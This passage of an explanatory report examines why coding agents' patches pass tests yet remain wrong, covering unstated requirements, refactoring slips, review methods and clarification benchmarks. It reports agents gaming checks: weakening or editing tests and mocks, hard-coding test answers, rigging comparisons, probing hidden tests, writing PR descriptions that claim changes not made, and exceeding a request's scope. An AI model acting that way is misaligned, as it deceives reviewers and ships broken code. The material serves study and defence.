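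Recovery was common on Terminal-Bench too, where 71% of successful runs had overcome at least one error. Zhao and colleagues also found that 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one error signal, while 37% of the failed runs did so before recovery became impossible.

The automatic checker refuted 150 of the 182 claims that the researchers linked to a defect, so finding such claims is feasible. But the failed runs contained 4,741 refuted claims, about 26 for every linked claim, so a useful alarm would have to pick out the ones that the final patch relies on.

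Giving a monitor the task's requirements helps it catch some errors. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial runs and judge whether they had already gone irreversibly wrong. When the agent had neglected a requirement, the monitor caught 3% of cases when given only the task's name and 22% when also given the core requirements.

Some remarks in an agent's reasoning could be worth a closer look even when the tests pass. While adding a standard array method to qutebrowser, an agent left in a line that made the method show up when a program loops over an array's properties. It reasoned that "tests won't check", and the patch passed. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest flagging such remarks and hedged guesses like "Probably exact", but they have not measured how many defects this would find or how many harmless changes it would flag.

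### Requirements that nobody wrote down

An agent can avoid all of these false beliefs by reading the task and the code more carefully, but careful reading won't reveal a requirement that appears in neither. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) proposes a measure for such cases, the intent violation rate. Among solutions that pass all the visible tests, it is the share that fail at least one hidden test of something the developer wanted but did not say.

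The researchers built a pilot benchmark from 49 short Python problems. They wrote a complete description of each problem, then removed some of its conditions before giving it to the models. Each removed condition became a hidden test.

One complete description, which specifies the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order, is shortened to "Return the unique elements in a list." In the visible test, the input is `[-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]` and the correct output is `[-2, 4, 6]`. This input is already sorted, so a function that removes repeats and keeps the original order will pass. In the hidden test, the input is `[-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3]` and the correct output is `[-2, 0, 3, 5]`. The same function fails this test because it returns `[-2, 0, 5, 3]`.

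Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions to this problem. All five of Claude's solutions and three of GPT-4.1's passed the visible test, but all eight failed the hidden one. The violation rate includes only solutions that pass the visible test, so it was 100% for both models.

Averaged over the problems, the rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95% confidence interval 40.4 to 68.1%) and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 (50.0 to 76.5%). The intervals overlap too much to rank the models.

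Nobody could have guessed some of the hidden rules. In one problem, the models were told to swap the case of each letter in a string and leave other characters unchanged. The hidden rule contradicts this instruction by requiring a string without letters to be reversed, so `1234` becomes `4321`. Another problem asks for a sorted copy of a list, and the hidden rule is to sort in descending order if the first and last numbers have an even sum.

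The results for individual problems also suggest that missing information accounts for much of the rate. On 25 problems, every solution that passed the visible test failed a hidden one, whichever model wrote it. For GPT-4.1, the same was true of only two more problems. Haing and colleagues point out that such a consistent pattern cannot be random noise, but descriptions that left out something the models needed would also produce it.

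Passing a hidden test doesn't necessarily show that a model understood the intent either. In a problem about prime factors, the hidden condition was again ascending order. Every solution by both models met it, but the usual way of finding prime factors produces them in that order.

The researchers confirmed that a correct reference solution passes all the hidden tests, but that shows only that the tests fit the complete descriptions. They report no results for the models on the complete descriptions, or for human programmers on the shortened ones, so we can't say how much of the 54.5% or 63.5% a better model could have avoided. It is also unclear whether the models saw the visible tests. According to the paper's text, they did, but the printed prompt template includes only the task.

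In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the agent's mistakes from gaps in the prompt. They count a requirement if the prompt states it, or if it follows from the prompt and the repository's documented behaviour. To show that a patch breaks such a requirement, their system has to write a test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second language model then checks whether the prompt calls for the tested behaviour.

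One task in their data was to let programs in a small language assign values to every second element of a list, or to the elements in reverse. With this feature, `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the list `a`. The agent's patch copied values one at a time from the list it was overwriting, so `[1, 2, 3]` would become `[1, 2, 1]` instead of `[3, 2, 1]`. The prompt did not mention assigning a list to itself, but anyone implementing assignment can be expected to think of it. The benchmark's tests assigned only between separate lists, so the patch passed.

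In another task, users could write `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv` to send output to a file. The prompt did not make clear what should happen if the file name itself contained a colon. The reference solution handled this case and many agents' patches did not, but Yao and colleagues count the unclear requirement as a defect in the prompt.

By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) on five benchmarks violated a requirement. That rate is a better measure of agents' mistakes than the DevIntent figures, although it relies on language models to identify what a prompt implies. The reversed string would probably not count as a violation, because nothing in the prompt suggests that rule.

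### Rules of a business domain

Business software has many rules that a newcomer would not guess, and some are in the code but easy to overlook. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote parts of an old system. The agent kept the rules that appeared as explicit checks but dropped several that worked through optional parameters or settings. One of the dropped rules used a parameter called `NaoEnergia` to remove the energy type from a list of consumption types. Another stopped users from deleting codes that the system relied on as defaults. Without that rule, the new version can look complete until somebody deletes one of the codes.

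According to *PRAXIS* (2026), the root cause of agents' difficulties with code for specialised domains is missing tacit knowledge, meaning the business rules and working conventions that developers learn on the job and never document. The paper proposes letting an agent practise development work in a codebase, record what it learns, and retrieve those notes when later work involves the same code. This could help with a rule like `NaoEnergia`, but it can't recover a rule that isn't reflected in the code.

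*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) deals with rules that exist only in experts' heads. Its example is a made-up program that recommends cat breeds. An owner with an allergy wants a large, fluffy, affectionate cat. In the program's data, Persian and Siberian cats both match these preferences, but only the Siberian satisfies the allergy rule. An agent that ranks breeds by preference alone will choose the Persian, and a test that checks only the preferences will pass.

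An expert can spot this mistake immediately, but if they correct only one answer, the agent still won't know what to do for the next owner. It might add a special case for this owner and leave the general fault unfixed. If the explanation stays in a chat or a review comment, another agent can make the same mistake later.

Castle and Rubeck turn the correction into a recorded counterexample. The expert supplies the right answer and the reason for it, in this case that a preference can never override a hard rule. A person with the authority to set policy approves the case. The agent then adds the general rule to a written policy document and revises the code to match. The rule must be no broader than the case justifies. The team keeps every approved case on record and selects some as permanent tests. Because the tests check only certain fields, a person or a capable model also compares the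 program's outputs with the written policy.

In their trial with the small model GPT-5.4-mini, 8 of 14 prepared cases exposed a missing or mistaken rule. The researchers then compared three ways of using what the agent had learned, on 21 cases that it had not seen:

| What the final program came from | Unseen cases passed |
|---|---|
| The original policy and the raw examples | 14 of 21 |
| The revised written policy | 17 of 21 |
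| Code repaired after each counterexample | 16 of 21 |

In a separate run, the model had the complete policy from the start and passed all 21 cases. This suggests that missing rules caused most of the failures, and that writing down a general rule may work better than leaving the agent to infer it from examples. But each figure comes from a single run on a synthetic program, and a difference of three cases could easily be chance. The method also cannot supply a rule until a case shows that it is needed.

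### A slip during refactoring

An agent can also understand the task and the code but still make a mistake while editing. Wang, Huang and colleagues found no false claim behind the defects in about a third of the failed runs they studied. In one run, the agent had to move several functions into a new file. It correctly listed a function called `solr_update` among them and deleted it from the old file, but did not add it to the new one. The tests caught this error at once because the program could no longer import the function.

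A smaller slip can be harder to notice. Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) recounts a case in which a language model was refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. While moving a block from one file to another, the model changed a `break` to a `continue`. The original code was probably more complicated, but a simplified version could look like this:

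```python
while True:
    batch = read_next()
    if batch.error:
        log(batch.error)
        break
    process(batch)
```

The `break` exits the loop after the program logs the error. With `continue`, the program returns to the top of the loop and tries to read again, repeating forever if the error persists. In the real incident, this infinite loop crashed the system. A test of the simplified version that never triggers the error would pass with either statement.

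The moved code was supposed to behave as before, so the task involved no hidden rule, and a more detailed description would hardly have helped. Bruce Schneier, who writes the blog, calls this a failure of processing integrity. He thinks particular patches could prevent this exact failure, but that the larger problem is much harder to solve. According to a reader's comment under the post, the tool's developer proposed letting the model copy and paste code to reduce transcription errors.

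## Changes to tests and mocks that hide a wrong change

In most of the examples so far, an error survived because no test reached it. Sometimes a test catches the error while the agent is still working. The agent can then correct its code, but it can also make the test pass without fixing the error. Either way, the final test run shows all tests passing.

Suppose the shop's suite contains a test that attempts two refunds of 60 on a charge of 100. The second attempt must fail, and the total paid back must be 60. The agent's code lets both refunds through, so the test fails. Any of these changes would turn it green:

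| Change | In the refund test |
|---|---|
| Weakened assertion | The test now checks only that the first refund succeeds |
| Skipped test | A marker tells the test runner to leave this test out |
| Expected value copied from the output | The program paid back 120, so the test now expects two successful refunds and a total of 120 |
| Code written for the tested input only | The function refuses a second refund if the charge has the ID used in the test |
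| Altered mock | The mock payment service now gives answers that suit the faulty code |

Code written for the tested input leaves the test files untouched, so a search for edited tests will not find it.

### When changing a test is right

Teams also change tests for good reasons. If the shop decided that staff could add up to 20% to a refund as compensation, a total of 120 would become correct, and the team would have to change the expected total from 60 to 120. An agent that had copied the program's wrong output would make the same edit.

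An update to a test or mock is legitimate when a source other than the program's output, such as the task text or new documentation for the payment service, makes the old expectation wrong. Without such a source, the failing test is evidence against the code, and the edit removes that evidence.

An agent can remove evidence of a wrong change without intending to deceive anyone, for example when it edits a test that it judges to be out of date. A suspicious edit can also be harmless. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that Google's agent Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the script that ran the tests. Its solution was correct in all of these cases, and the researchers think it had learned in training to clean up its own test files.

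Agents respond to test failures, so they can also fail to update a test that needs changing but still passes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour.

### A mock that matches the wrong code

In a second version of the refund function, the shop doesn't keep its own count of refunds. It asks the payment service how much has already gone back to the customer, and the service leaves it to the shop to enforce the limit. After one refund of 60, the real service returns:

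```python
{"amount": 100, "amount_refunded": 60}
```

The agent writes:

```python
def refund(charge_id, amount):
    charge = payments.get_charge(charge_id)
    already = charge.get("refunded_amount", 0)
    if already + amount > charge["amount"]:
        raise RefundError("refunds exceed charge")
    payments.send_refund(charge_id, amount)
```

The condition is right this time, but the field name is wrong. When a field does not exist, `get` returns the default, which is 0 here. The project's mock uses the real name, so the function reads 0 both times and the test for two refunds fails. The agent sees that the code and the mock use different names, and it changes the mock:

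```diff
 class MockPayments:
     def __init__(self):
-        self.charge = {"amount": 100, "amount_refunded": 0}
+        self.charge = {"amount": 100, "refunded_amount": 0}

     def get_charge(self, charge_id):
         return self.charge

     def send_refund(self, charge_id, amount):
-        self.charge["amount_refunded"] += amount
+        self.charge["refunded_amount"] += amount
```

In the test, the first refund now sets the renamed field to 60. The function rejects the second refund because 60 + 60 is more than 100, so the test passes. In production, the service still sends `amount_refunded`, so the function still reads 0, and a customer who returns two items gets 120 back on a charge of 100.

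The test has not changed, so a reviewer who reads it will find the right scenario and expected result. The code and the mock also agree with each other. To see the error, the reviewer has to know what the real service returns. If the service had renamed the field, the same patch would be correct.

The default of 0 makes the error harder to notice. If the agent had written `charge["refunded_amount"]`, the function would have crashed on the first real refund.

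In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents' mocks match carefully prepared ones. They removed the mocks from 165 test suites for Java and Python projects and had three agents, all using the April 2026 model DeepSeek-v4-pro, write new ones. The researchers saved an agent's version only once it passed, so nearly everything the agents delivered passed its tests.

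However, the mocks' prepared answers often differed from the originals. On the Python tasks, the agents' answers had an average F1 score of 49%. (F1 combines the share of the agent's answers that match the reference with the share of the reference's answers that the agent reproduced.) The same model scored 64% when it wrote the mocks in one attempt and could not run anything. Perhaps an agent that can run the tests adjusts its mock until the tests pass, whether or not the real component would behave that way. But the study did not test this explanation, and on Java the agents' mocks matched somewhat better than the average for models working in one attempt.

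A different answer may still be right, since several values may serve a test equally well. The researchers had also removed the real components' code from the project, so the agents had to guess more than usual.

### How often agents add mocks and change tests

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) is the largest study of agents' mocks. It covers about 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Hora and Robbes identified agents' commits by author and co-author names. Among commits that touched test files, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

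Some of that difference comes from which projects use agents. Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors in the same repository. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors, which they class as a small effect. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

The study also cannot show how often a mock hides an error. It counts a commit if the changed test lines contain a new name that includes a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", but it does not check whether the mock behaves like the real component or whether somebody altered it to make a test pass. The agent's edit to `MockPayments` would not count, because the changed lines contain no such name.

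Milanese and colleagues compared test changes in 18,375 pull requests that involved an agent with those in 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, pull requests with an agent more often added tests and less often modified or deleted existing ones. When they modified a test, they more often added an assertion, but the researchers detected no difference in how often assertions were removed.

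This is some evidence against the idea that agents routinely strip test suites of their checks. Agents and developers both rarely removed a test's last assertion. These removals were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of those, agents made them far more often than developers did. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't establish whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. The data also include only merged pull requests, so they omit any edit that a reviewer caught and rejected.

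### Experiments that tempt agents to cheat

A system is reward hacking when it raises its measured score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Two benchmarks from 2025 were designed to provoke this in coding agents.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the task description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a changed test requires that 7 is not prime. The instructions told the agent to stop and explain any conflict. An agent that passed the changed tests must therefore have violated the description. The leading models of the time often passed them on tasks from SWE-bench, but did so much less on short, self-contained problems.

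Some agents edited the tests despite an explicit instruction not to, and some added a special case for the tested input. Others returned an object that was equal to anything the test compared it with, or counted the test's calls to a function so that it could return two different results for the same input.

Some models cheated much less when they could end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

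EvilGenie gave agents difficult programming problems and let them edit the test files. On 145 well-posed problems, the three commercial agents rarely wrote the test answers into their code or tampered with the tests. On nine other problems, the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, and each agent wrote the test answers into its code for two to four of them. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that tests that reject correct solutions, such as those OpenAI found in its audits, also make agents more likely to game them.

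A May 2026 revision of EvilGenie added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant overall trend over time, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that the behaviour may have moved to harder tasks, since the problems stayed the same while the models improved.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used larger tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests used several features together. All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the known test inputs in a table.

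The researchers treat the whole gap between visible and hidden tests as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program written in good faith but with a bug in how two features interact would also produce a gap. In both cases, though, the program is wrong for anyone relying on the visible tests. The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000.

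The behaviour persists in the newest models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same agent program. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

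METR uses such tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither figure robust and believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

All four of these studies used artificial tasks, and ImpossibleBench deliberately made honest success impossible, so a team can't use their rates to estimate how many of its own pull requests contain a gamed test.

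### Running the old tests on the new code

The simplest check is to restore the test files and mocks to their state before the change and run the tests on the new code. In the refund example, the restored mock uses `amount_refunded` again, the function reads 0, and the test for two refunds fails. Restoring the files also brings back skipped tests, deleted assertions and overwritten expected values.

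Somebody then has to explain each failure, because a legitimate change should make some old tests fail. Other old tests may not run at all, for instance if the change renamed a function they call.

Old tests can't catch code written to fit them, and they may not cover the changed behavior. If the agent had added the test for two refunds itself, the old suite might have covered only single refunds, and all of its tests would pass. Running the new tests with the old mock would help in that case, because it would expose the renamed field.

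A team can also prevent edits to the tests by giving the agent read-only access to them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this worked best for models like Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by modifying tests. It did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or rigging comparisons. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Both restrictions also prevent the agent from making legitimate test updates, so a person or a separate agent has to make them.

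### Reviewing test edits separately

A reviewer can read a patch's test changes before reading the new code, which can make those changes look natural. For each removed assertion, skipped test, changed expected value or altered mock, the reviewer looks for the requirement or document that justifies it, since a test failure alone does not.

A tool can list these edits, but flagging every change to test code would produce too many alerts. In the Java data, about 60% of merged pull requests changed test code, whether or not an agent was involved. It makes more sense to flag only changes to existing tests and mocks, because adding a new test removes no evidence.

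This kind of review misses code written for the tested input. It also misses the renamed field if the reviewer doesn't know the payment service, since renaming a field in a mock looks like routine maintenance.

A language model can review an agent's solution for cheating. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 read each problem and the agent's solution. On the well-posed problems, it caught every known case of cheating and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. EvilGenie had only 12 confirmed cases in total, though, and its programs were short. Zhong and colleagues found that models detected 86 to 89% of cheating on self-contained problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to ordinary pull requests.

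### Comparing mocks with the real component

A recorded response from the real payment service would show the correct field name. A team can store such recordings and have a program check that each mock uses the same fields and types. This catches mistakes that the code and the mock share, because the recording is independent of both.

A recording covers only the requests someone made, and it goes out of date when the service changes. It also captures the structure of a response better than it predicts the values. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared several ways of imitating a service. The methods that relied on recordings or fixed patterns recovered part of the structure but almost never reproduced the values, and they passed at most 7% of the test scenarios. The paper promotes a competing tool, so its scenarios may favour that tool. The structure alone would have been enough to reveal the refund mistake.

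Another option is to run some tests without mocks. Payment companies often provide a test environment where no real money moves. Attempting two refunds of 60 on a charge of 100 there would show the error.

Some projects restrict mocking in their instructions for agents. The instructions in browser-use, a tool that lets language models operate a web browser, forbid mocks for everything except the language model. Hora and Robbes nevertheless found five agent commits in the project that added mocks, and two of them seemed to mock something other than the language model.

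Tests against real components are slower, can fail for reasons unrelated to the change, and are often impractical. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which 83% of tests with mocks used them because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Recording real answers is difficult for the same reasons.

A test also can't make a real service fail on demand. Ning and colleagues give the example of a payment function that may try up to three times, but retries only if the bank's server does not respond in time. Their mock times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A faulty version calls the bank a third time after the approval. Both versions report success, so a test that checks only the result passes either way. The mock counts the calls, so a test can catch the fault by checking that there were exactly two. A test environment that always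 responds in time would never trigger the retry.

### Inserting small faults

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would fail if the code were wrong. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the suite has detected the fault. If every test passes, the altered program, called a mutant, has survived, and the suite may leave some behaviour unchecked. The tool then undoes the change and tries another.

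In the refund function, removing `already +` from the condition makes the test for two refunds fail. Replacing `>` with `>=` would wrongly refuse a refund of the full charge, but no test covers that case, so the mutant survives.

Even tests written by developers leave such gaps. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes a tool that uses the preset responses in existing mocks to write additional tests. In the paper's experiments, these tests detected some inserted faults that the developers' tests had missed.

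Mutation testing can also show which faults a test suite no longer catches after an edit. The team confirms that the old and new tests both pass on the unaltered code, then runs both against the same mutants and looks for faults that only the old tests detect. Ning and colleagues used a similar comparison for mocks. They inserted faults in a program's calls to other components, for example by repeating a call, dropping it or changing the order of two calls. The agents' mocks were no better at exposing these faults than mocks that models wrote in a single attempt, although the agents' tests ran successfully more often.

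Mutation testing has trouble detecting the renamed field. The code and the altered mock agree, so the tests detect most faults in the limit and the suite looks strong. One clue is that the tests still pass when the tool changes the default from 0 to 50, because the mock always supplies `refunded_amount`. A reviewer who checked when the program uses that default would find that it does so on every real refund. But a large project can have many surviving mutants, some of which don't change the program's behaviour at all, so a reviewer could easily overlook this one.

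Mutation testing also assumes that the tests' expected values are correct. If the agent has copied the wrong total of 120 into the test, and a mutant happens to enforce the limit correctly, the test fails on that mutant and the tool records the correct behavior as another detected fault.

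## Establishing what a change was meant to do

To judge a whole patch, a reviewer needs a statement of its purpose from outside the patch, just as they need one from outside an edited test. The agent wrote or could have edited everything in the patch, and it usually wrote the pull request description too.

### Where to look for the purpose

The original request is the best starting point because it came before the agent formed any view of the task. In the shop's case, it makes clear that the limit applies to total refunds, but not whether failed refunds count toward the total.

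If the request is an issue, maintainers often narrow the proposal or change their minds in the discussion below it. A reviewer who reads only the first post may check the patch against something the project has since dropped. The discussion can also end without a decision, and a casual commenter doesn't have a maintainer's authority. Reviewers may not find the issue at all. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), developers often fail to link their pull requests to issues, and reviewing code without knowing the requirements can lead to poorer reviews.

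Some requests come with acceptance criteria, the conditions for calling the work finished. In the refund task, the criterion "A second refund of 60 on a charge of 100 fails" would have settled the most important case. But criteria have the same weakness as tests, because an agent can handle every listed case correctly and get an unlisted one wrong.

Project rules are requirements that people don't repeat in each request, such as storing all amounts in cents. Many teams keep them in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read when they start work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that agents follow the instructions in these files well, but that the files did not generally improve success rates and raised the cost of running the agent by over 20%.

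Following a rule becomes a problem when the rule is out of date. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Without a corrective instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed a stale instruction file instead of the existing code. A reviewer who treats the same file as the authority will approve the result. Knowing why a rule exists also helps, but *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of rule files in which 74% of the directives gave no reason.

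The agent's plan and its pull request description are evidence of what the agent believed. If the plan for the refund task reads "reject any refund larger than the charge", a reviewer who compares it with the request can spot the misreading before looking at any code. Neither text establishes what the requester wanted unless the requester read it and agreed, and then only on the points they noticed.

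### When the description repeats the mistake

An agent might describe its first refund function like this: "Adds a refund limit. Refunds larger than the original charge now raise an error. Includes tests for accepted and rejected refunds." The description is accurate, but the agent misread "total refunds" and based the code, the tests and the description on that misreading, so all three agree. Comparing the description with the code shows whether the agent reported its work accurately, but not whether the change does what was requested.

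The circularity can extend to the specification, a document that sets out what the software should do before anyone writes the code. In six of the student projects examined in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), agents committed every specification. The study found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write one, the shortest being "you can write the spec". Other prompts dictated the sections, so a specification committed by an agent can still contain a person's own requirements. But a specification written from the shortest prompt consists mostly of the agent's guesses, so checking the code against it is little better than checking it against the agent's description.

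Studies that measure agreement have the same problem. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared pull request descriptions with individual commit messages and found a median similarity of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for humans. An agent normally writes both texts in its pull requests, so a misunderstanding repeated in both would not lower the score. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

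*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' descriptions with their code changes and found that the two were generally consistent. If most of an agent's pull requests match their descriptions, including many of the incorrect ones, a match is only weak evidence that a change is correct.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

A mismatch is more informative, because at least one of the two texts must be wrong or incomplete. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a consistency score between 0 and 1:

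`score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type`

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The second part checks whether the changed files include the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The third part compares the wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. The file check has the most weight because it is the easiest to verify.

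The researchers flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61. They also read 974 pull requests and found 432 whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all. They sorted these into eight types. In the most common type, at 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text.

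To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the flagged descriptions were not clearly misaligned. Recall was 0.548, so the score missed nearly half of the clearly misaligned descriptions. The researchers had also chosen the cutoff of 0.61 for its performance on hand-labelled data, so both figures may be too high. The 1.7% is the share that the score flagged, and the true share of misleading descriptions could be quite different.

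Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap may not mean that reviewers distrust inaccurate descriptions, because more than half of the flagged pull requests (234 of 406) came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many of them may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the code change isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", for work in progress, or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". An agent that opens a pull request with a plan and then stops leaves a list of changes but no code to merge, however well it described them.

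The study doesn't report how many of the 406 were empty or unfinished. Without Copilot, the paper's figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest, which reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to 20. The association remained in a regression that controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change, so Copilot is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the listed controls don't include whether the agent had finished.

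Acceptance of a pull request is also a poor measure of its correctness. Tanaka and Fan (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

The refund description above would probably pass the consistency check, whose score doesn't depend on the shop's request. The description is short, like the code change, it mentions tests that the agent did add, and its wording suits the task.

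### A list of checkable statements

A reviewer can avoid the circularity by writing down what the request requires before reading the patch or its description. Each statement should be specific enough that somebody could show it to be false, and each needs a source. A requirement that nobody can trace to a source goes under "undecided", however reasonable it sounds. For the refund task, the list might look like this:

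| | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Must change | After a refund of 60 on a charge of 100, another refund of 60 fails | "Total refunds" in the request |
| Must change | A rejected refund sends no money and does not add to the recorded total | Follows from the limit |
| Must stay the same | A refund of 100 on a fresh charge of 100 succeeds, and so does a refund of 40 after one of 60 | Existing behaviour, and the request forbids only totals above the charge |
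| Out of scope | Who may issue refunds, and how the shop calculates charges | Absent from the request, so the requester should confirm |
| Undecided | Does a refund that fails at the payment service count toward the limit? | None |
| Undecided | What should happen to charges that staff have already over-refunded? | None |
| Undecided | Must the limit hold if two members of staff submit refunds at the same moment? | "Never" suggests yes |

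The first statement is enough to expose the agent's original condition. The third would catch a function that wrongly refuses a full refund.

The last question is easy to miss. If two requests arrive together, both can read a recorded total of zero before either updates it, and both refunds go through. Taken literally, "never" rules this out, but preventing it would take a larger change than correcting one condition, so the requester should decide whether to make that change.

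The agent should not be able to settle open questions by editing the list to suit its code. Castle and Rubeck, whose method turns experts' corrections into written policy, require every instruction to the agent to state the authority for the change and the existing rules and approved behaviour that must be preserved. If these conflict, or the permission is unclear, the agent changes no files and asks a question. A reviewer first decides whether the program follows the current policy, and only then whether the policy should change.

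A written boundary can also affect what the agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Code on harmless tasks, with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The paper warns that an agent given such a statement may match its actions to the text instead of working out the boundary. An incomplete list of exclusions may therefore protect only the items on it.

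Stating a constraint doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it. Abdo and Brom cite the ANCHOR benchmark, which sets constraints on, for example, the scope of a change and how the agent must validate it. The best system met 70.1% of the individual requirements, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every scored item.

### Whether agents ask about what is missing

An agent could most directly remedy the unstated conditions behind the intent violation rate by noticing the undecided points and asking about them before writing code. How well agents do this depends heavily on whether they are told to ask.

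In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems. One left out the goal, one left out technical conditions, and one replaced a precise term with a loose one. They tested 11 models and agents, all with instructions that encouraged them to ask questions. The questions in the agents' first replies covered 77 to 87% of the key points about the goal but only 54 to 66% of the missing technical conditions. Over a longer conversation, the best agent recovered 95% of the conditions and the worst 39%.

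Vague words caused the most trouble. In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89% of the clear problems, but only about 9% when it was given unclear versions of them, and 7% when a loose term made them unclear. An agent can more easily notice a missing sorting order than notice that "clean up" might mean several things.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to ask questions. They inserted three to five gaps into each task, such as a missing value, two contradictory requirements, or an instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps. On software tasks adapted from SWE-bench Pro, four leading models of early 2026 solved 67 to 85% with full information, but only 1 to 9% when they had to ask about the gaps.

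The benchmark's design makes the fall steeper than a team should expect in ordinary work. The benchmark includes only tasks that models could hardly ever pass by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to succeed. The models found 24 to 36% of the gaps, so they would rarely find all of them in one task. Even so, the agents either missed most of the gaps or filled them with assumptions.

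Many of these gaps appear only once the work is under way. On the benchmark's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11% when it had only the task text. Questions asked only at the start would miss most of them, so the list of undecided points will probably need additions as the agent works.

Newer models benefit a lot from asking questions when their instructions require it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent had to question a simulated client first and then build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models after asking, passing 67%.

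Each agent also took a quiz about the requirements in a separate run, so that the quiz could not influence the code. When an agent answered a question correctly, its software met that requirement 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 34 to 68% when it answered incorrectly. Asking an agent to explain a requirement in its own words is therefore an easy way to find misunderstandings, but it won't find them all. In 6 to 8% of cases, the agent explained the requirement correctly and then failed to implement it.

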